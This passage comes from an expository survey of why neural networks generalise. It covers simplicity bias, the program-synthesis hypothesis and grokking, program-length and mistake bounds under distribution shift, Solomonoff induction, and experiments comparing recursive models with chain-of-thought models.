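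Training could still favour different functions from those that random weights produce. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks without using information about gradient descent. They multiplied the probability of each complexity among random networks by the chance that the most accurate functions at that complexity would fit the sample. The predictions captured the main trends for three targets and several sample sizes. This agrees with a 2021 study by some of the same researchers, which found that gradient descent arrives at particular functions about as often as drawing random weights until a network fits.

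The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and test error rose with σ and with the number of layers in the chaotic regime. They measured complexity by the density of boundaries between classes. By this measure, larger σ made complex functions more common among random networks. When they corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank, as it had for complex targets with 7-bit inputs. They could not calculate the predictions that had worked on the small problem because these systems were too large.

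They say their account addresses why networks generalise at all, not why one good network does better than another. They expect gradient descent to add other preferences, particularly through the features it learns, and suspect that these account for much of the recent progress of large language models. Larger language models have been found to have shorter codes at the same loss. This suggests that trained networks are compressible at that scale too, but it does not show that the preference in random networks is the cause.

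A preference for simple functions does not prevent a network from learning complex ones. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, illustrates this with a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks fitted randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images with no training errors. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the 166,000-bit list of random labels can reproduce them from the images. The same training procedure can therefore return a short program or a very long one, depending on the data, so any guarantee has to be based on the network that training actually returned.

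### Furman's program-synthesis hypothesis

Furman (2026) argues more broadly that deep learning works because it carries out a practical search for simple programs built from reusable parts, and that in doing so it approximates Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. His essay, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, published on the forum LessWrong in January, presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers already hold informally.

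His main evidence comes from researchers who have reverse-engineered trained networks. In one case, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent, a pattern called *grokking*. By then, the network represented numbers as angles on a circle and added them with trigonometric identities.

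The two stages differ greatly in program length. The training set has about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, and listing their answers takes about 26,000 bits. A Python function that adds two numbers modulo 113 takes about 160 bits. With δ = 0.01, the length bound is 3 per cent for the function and vacuous for the list. The list and the function both fit the training data, and the network had the same number of weights in both stages.

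Furman acknowledges that weight decay drove the change in this case, and that it is unclear how far the explanation extends. His other main example is an image classifier whose car detector combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. He also notes that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, which would make sense if they had learned similar programs.

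These examples show that training can produce compact algorithms, but not how often it does so. Most trained networks look far messier inside. Furman replies that we may be studying them at the wrong level, like neuroscientists trying to understand a games console by probing single transistors. This may be right, but it only explains why we might have missed compact algorithms in these networks. He also accepts that the hypothesis is not yet precise, because nobody has defined what counts as a program in a continuous space of weights, or explained how gradient descent could search for one efficiently.

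One commenter objects that all networks of a given architecture have the same length as programs, so Furman must mean that training finds simple *functions*. Furman disagrees, because gradient descent works on a particular set of weights, and two networks that compute the same function can change differently under further training. He is referring to a network's "effective program", which can be simple even when the network has many weights, if some units never activate or duplicate others. The commenter's version is enough for the length bound, which depends on whether the function has a short description and not on how the network implements it. Furman's distinction matters for explaining how training arrives at such a function.

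### Short programs that training misses

In the comments, Furman concedes that gradient descent differs from an ideal search for short programs. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but a learner that could find it in a practical amount of time would break the cryptography that relies on such functions. Parities of many hidden bits also have short programs that are hard to learn, as experiments with labels alone have shown.

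A commenter describes an experiment in which a network had to classify several simple images and report whether the number of positive answers was odd. Training on the final answer alone stopped working at about four images. When training also included the correct answer for each image, the network could handle up to 20. The program for 20 images is hardly longer than the one for four, so program length does not explain the difference.

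Another objection is that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) make a real difference in practice. If training strongly favoured short programs in any reasonable language, these choices might be expected to matter little. The commenter suggests that the choice of language may matter more when there are few examples. The choice of language also affects the length bound more when there are few examples.

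Standard regularisers can also work against short exact programs. Chatterjee and Sudijono's compiled networks use a switch with a large weight to choose between two values. If the values go up to 1,000, that weight is 2,000, which adds 4 million to a squared penalty but takes only 11 bits to write. Halving the switch's constants cuts that part of the penalty to 1 million and saves only about one bit per constant, but the switch then gives wrong answers whenever the value it should ignore is above 500. If such values are rare in training, weight decay may favour the broken switch. An MDL objective would keep the exact one if listing the errors took more bits than halving the constants saved. Musat's theorem avoids this conflict by capping the size of every weight.

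In 2025 Abudi and co-authors trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Even when a network started at a perfect solution, training with standard regularisers moved it to a worse approximation, whereas training with an MDL objective kept the solution.

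## Does the guarantee survive when new data differ from the training data?

The program-length bound limits the error on new examples from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, a program that was right on every training example may be wrong on every new one. Some guarantees still hold when the source changes, but they either limit the total number of mistakes made by a learner that keeps receiving correct labels or need an extra assumption about which parts of the input matter.

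### Where the proof fails

The proof depends on the fact that a program with error rate e on the source of the training examples fits n examples from that source with probability (1 − e)^n. A program that is wrong only on inputs this source never produces has e = 0, so no amount of training data will reveal its errors.

In an example from the paper by Yang and colleagues on recursive language models, a string should be labelled 1 if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, such as 000111. The training inputs have at most four bits, so the only ones labelled 1 are 01 and 0011. A learner could return the general rule, or a lookup rule that gives 1 to those two strings and 0 to everything else. The two rules agree on all 31 strings of up to four bits but disagree on every longer string that should be labelled 1.

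As Python expressions, the lookup rule takes 17 characters and the general rule takes 30. At eight bits per character, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bounds on their true error are 1.0 and 1.7 per cent. Both bounds hold, because both rules have zero true error on the training source. Neither bound applies to longer strings, and a learner who prefers shorter programs will choose the lookup rule.

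Under a milder change, in which no input becomes more than C times as likely, a program's error can grow by at most a factor of C. In the coin-toss example, the new source made 011 and 100 four times as likely, and the first-bit program's error rose by exactly that factor. No value of C satisfies this condition for the longer strings, because they had zero probability in training.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

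Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1987 does without a source altogether. As *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes it, an adversary fixes a target rule and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order. The learner predicts each label and then receives the correct one. A weighted vote over all programs works as follows:

1. Give each program h the weight 2^(−|h|).
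2. For each input, add up the weights of the remaining programs that output 0 and of those that output 1. Predict the label with the larger total.
3. When the correct label arrives, discard every program that got it wrong.

The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and the learner discards them. After M mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−M). The target h* is never wrong, so its weight of 2^(−|h*|) is still part of that total. Hence 2^(−|h*|) ≤ 2^(−M), or

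M ≤ |h*|.

If the target is 400 bits long, the learner makes at most 400 mistakes, no matter how many inputs it sees or who chooses them. For N programs of equal weight, the limit is log₂ N mistakes. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives this limit for the *halving algorithm*, the unweighted version of the vote.

The table applies the vote to the four programs of the coin-toss example. The last two inputs come from the changed source.

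| Input | Correct label | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 010 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | right |
| 101 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | wrong |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | right |
| 011 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | wrong |
| 100 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | right |

The majority program has three bits, so the vote can make at most three mistakes. The vote makes two, and after the second only the majority program remains. A learner that had settled on the first-bit program after four examples would have been wrong on every later input.

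This result depends on the vote. If a learner always predicts with the shortest remaining program, each mistake may eliminate only that program, and the learner may have to try nearly 2^400 others before reaching a 400-bit target. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) makes the same comparison between Bayesian prediction and MDL. The shortest fitting program has a good guarantee when the examples are independent and come from one source, but against an adversary its guarantee can be exponentially worse than the vote's.

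Program length also matters more when an adversary chooses the examples. When the training and new data came from the same source, about 530 examples were enough to learn the million-digit cut-off. An adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off might still lie. Whatever the learner predicts, some remaining cut-off makes it wrong, so the adversary can force a million mistakes, one for each digit.

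If no program is perfect, the learner can halve the weight of each program that errs instead of discarding it. Each mistake of the vote then reduces the total weight to at most three quarters of what it was, while a program with m mistakes keeps a weight of 2^(−|h|−m). It follows that, for every program h,

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + |h|).

*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses this method with unequal starting weights and rounds the multiple of m up to 3. The guarantee is weak when even the best program makes many mistakes. If it errs on 10 per cent of a long sequence, the vote may err on 24 per cent.

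### Solomonoff's theorem

Ray Solomonoff proved a version for probabilistic prediction in 1978. The hypotheses are now computable probability distributions over sequences, and each distribution ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The predictor M is the weighted sum of them all. If the sequence comes from the distribution μ, then

Σ E[ Σ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

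where the outer sum runs over all time steps, the inner sum runs over the possible next symbols a, and E is the average over sequences from μ.

The proof starts from the fact that M contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so M gives every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to M's is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence. On average, this logarithm equals the sum, over time steps, of the KL divergences between the true and predicted probabilities of the next symbol. Each divergence is at least as large as the squared difference in the theorem.

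For a 400-bit distribution, the total is at most 277. In a binary sequence, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 13,900, even if the sequence is infinite. If the sequence is deterministic, M can give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 400 times, the same limit as for the weighted vote, because each occasion uses up at least one of the 400 bits.

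The theorem's only assumption is that some computable distribution produces the data, an assumption that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls very weak. The symbols need not be independent. Chernov and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds, with the same limit, when each symbol is a label that the learner predicts after seeing an input. The proof does not depend on where the inputs come from.

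### When the mistakes occur

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors happen. Chernov and colleagues argue that M's universality rules out useful statements about its accuracy at any particular time. In one of their examples, a sequence has l zeros followed by 1s forever. After the zeros, M gives the first 1 a probability of at most roughly 2^(−K(l)), which is about one in a million for most values of l around a million. M therefore makes a large error at the change, after predicting about a million zeros correctly.

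The vote can likewise make no mistakes on a million training inputs and then make its full 400 immediately after a shift. In the example with blocks of 0s and 1s, the lookup rule has 2^104 times the weight of the general rule when training ends. If the vote includes only the general rule and lookup rules of different sizes, it wrongly rejects 000111, and the correct label eliminates the two-string lookup. A lookup rule with three strings takes 208 bits, which is still less than the general rule's 240, so the vote also wrongly rejects 00001111. A lookup rule with four strings takes 296 bits, so the general rule then has more weight and decides the vote.

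The learner recovers only because someone supplies the correct labels after the shift. If training stops and nobody corrects later predictions, the mistake bound does not apply, and the learner can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

### Approximating the ideal predictor

The vote over all programs and Solomonoff's predictor are both uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, notes that restricting the set of hypotheses gives computable versions. Limiting running time makes the vote computable, but there may still be about 2^400 programs to run. Hirahara and Nanashima construct a polynomial-time counterpart of Solomonoff's method for data generated by any fast randomised program. They assume that a fast algorithm can, on average, compute a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity. This is a strong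 assumption, since such an algorithm could distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator from coin tosses.

A trained network might still come close to the ideal. If training sequences come from many sources, the Bayesian mixture of those sources has the lowest possible average log loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines what happens when a predictor's average loss over whole sequences is η bits above that minimum.

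On a source with prior weight w, the total squared error can rise by an amount of order η/w. Suppose a deterministic source has a weight of one in a million, and about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture start with the same opening symbols. After this opening, a flawed predictor might give even odds for each of the next 10,000 symbols. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but only on those rare sequences, so the average loss rises by at most about 0.01 bits. On the rare source, the flaw adds 5,000 to the total squared error, whereas the total for the exact mixture is at most 14.

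In the weighted average over all sources, the same flaw adds less than 0.01 to the total. Average performance can therefore be good even when performance on a rare source is very poor. Li and Teng suggest giving rare but important sources a larger share of the training data. If this source supplied 1 per cent of the sequences and η were still 0.01, the total squared error on it would be at most about 9.

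### Bayesian learning on neural networks

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a Solomonoff-style bound for neural networks. The inputs may come from anywhere and in any order, and a probabilistic program labels each one 0 or 1. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in a box of finite size and updates it exactly by Bayes' rule after every label. It predicts the next label by averaging the predictions of all the networks in the box, weighted by their current probabilities.

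Let w* be any setting of the weights and ε any tolerance. Some share of the box's volume consists of networks whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input. Let C be the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. Over n examples,

total expected loss of the learner ≤ total expected loss of w* + C + nε,

with the loss on each label measured in bits.

The proof resembles Solomonoff's. The product of the learner's successive predictions is the average probability that networks in the box give to the whole label sequence. Dropping the contributions of all networks except those near w* can only lower this average. Each remaining network gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives it, and these networks occupy a share 2^(−C) of the box. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

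C is the net bits-back cost of a uniform distribution over the networks near w*. Suppose only 1,000 of a billion weights affect the predictions, and each must lie in a range one thousandth as wide as the box. C is then about 10,000 bits, and the other weights add nothing. With a million examples and ε = 0.001, the learner's total loss is at most 11,000 bits higher than that of w*, or 0.011 bits per label.

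Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning on neural networks, uses a similar volume. This volume is the share of weight settings whose average loss on the training distribution is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, the negative logarithm of this share grows like λ log₂(1/ε), where λ is the *learning coefficient*. The theory's main results assume independent inputs from one source and unlimited examples. Bushnaq avoids both assumptions by requiring networks to agree with w* on every input instead of on average. If w* is the correct rule, this stricter condition leaves a smaller volume, so C is larger than its counterpart in the standard theory. The post suggests the opposite, apparently by mistake.

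The bound covers changes of source in the same limited sense as the mistake bound. In Bushnaq's example, a classifier learns from pictures of animals outdoors and is then given indoor pictures. It could lose most of the 10,000 bits on the first indoor pictures, and it needs their correct labels to improve.

An earlier, more ambitious sketch of the proof tried to show that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is a form of Solomonoff's method with limits on program length, time and memory. One critic objected that the logarithmic bound holds for any prior over a countable set of hypotheses, so program length matters only if someone builds it into the prior. With continuous weights, the total error also grows with log n, and for large n this term outweighs the prior's contribution. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over weights already favours shorter programs. If part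 of a recurrent network can run a program stored in the other weights, a shorter program leaves more of those weights free, so it has a higher prior probability. But the construction behind this reply stored programs inefficiently, and its bound contained a large multiple of their length.

Limiting the programs might leave none that fits every label. Programs that output probabilities avoid this problem because a single surprising label does not rule them out.

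In the September post, the link with program length is still a conjecture. The post's definition of a neural network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials favours short programs. For transformers that write out intermediate steps, the attempted proof ran into difficulty because unused weights can interfere with the calculation. The established bound therefore depends on volume in weight space, and a short program need not occupy a large volume.

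The result also does not cover networks trained by gradient descent, which returns one setting of the weights instead of averaging over the whole box. The two methods can differ greatly. For example, exact Bayesian updating can learn parities with many hidden positions, but gradient descent in practice cannot.

### Hiding what should not matter

Yang and colleagues extend a description-length argument beyond the training data by restricting the information available to the learner, instead of relying on corrections after the shift.

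A language model usually writes its intermediate steps into one growing text, called a chain of thought, and reads all of it before choosing each new token. A *recursive* model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. This restriction has little benefit when the training and test data come from the same source, because a transformer that reads the whole text can identify the part that belongs to the current subproblem and apply the same rule to it. Doing so lengthens the transformer's description by at most a constant factor, so the length bound changes by about the same factor.

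Suppose the correct next token depends only on the visible part of the text, meaning the current subproblem and the work done on it so far. A rule that reads only this part and was right throughout training will then be right on new data wherever the same visible text occurs again, whatever larger problem surrounds it. This conclusion involves no probabilities, but it does not extend to subproblems that never appeared in training.

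A model that reads everything will lack this property if it finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the visible part. Such a rule must use the surrounding text. If it gave the same answers from the visible part alone, it would itself be a fitting rule that uses only the visible part, and no rule of that kind is so short. So it gets at least one subproblem wrong alone that it solves inside a training text. A preference for short programs favours this kind of shortcut, as it favoured the lookup rule.

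In the experiments, six-layer transformers evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10. Both kinds of model were trained on the same calculations, each at most 595 tokens long when written out in full. The table shows the share of correct final answers on new expressions, by the length of the calculation relative to that limit.

| Length relative to training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
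|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

Yang and colleagues planted six shortcuts to see whether they could cause such failures. In one, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model got every answer right on data like its training data but only 7 per cent right in the test, where it copied the planted value 93 per cent of the time. The recursive model got 87 per cent right in the test. Across all six shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3 and 15 per cent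 in the test, and the recursive model scored between 86 and 99.7 per cent.

These tests are good evidence that a model may learn a shortcut even when it could represent the correct rule. They do not show how common such shortcuts are in ordinary text, because the experimenters designed each shortcut to be visible to one model and hidden from the other. The recursive model also depends on someone dividing the training calculations into the right subproblems. If an answer depended on something outside the part visible to the recursive model, no amount of data would give it a rule that is right in every case.
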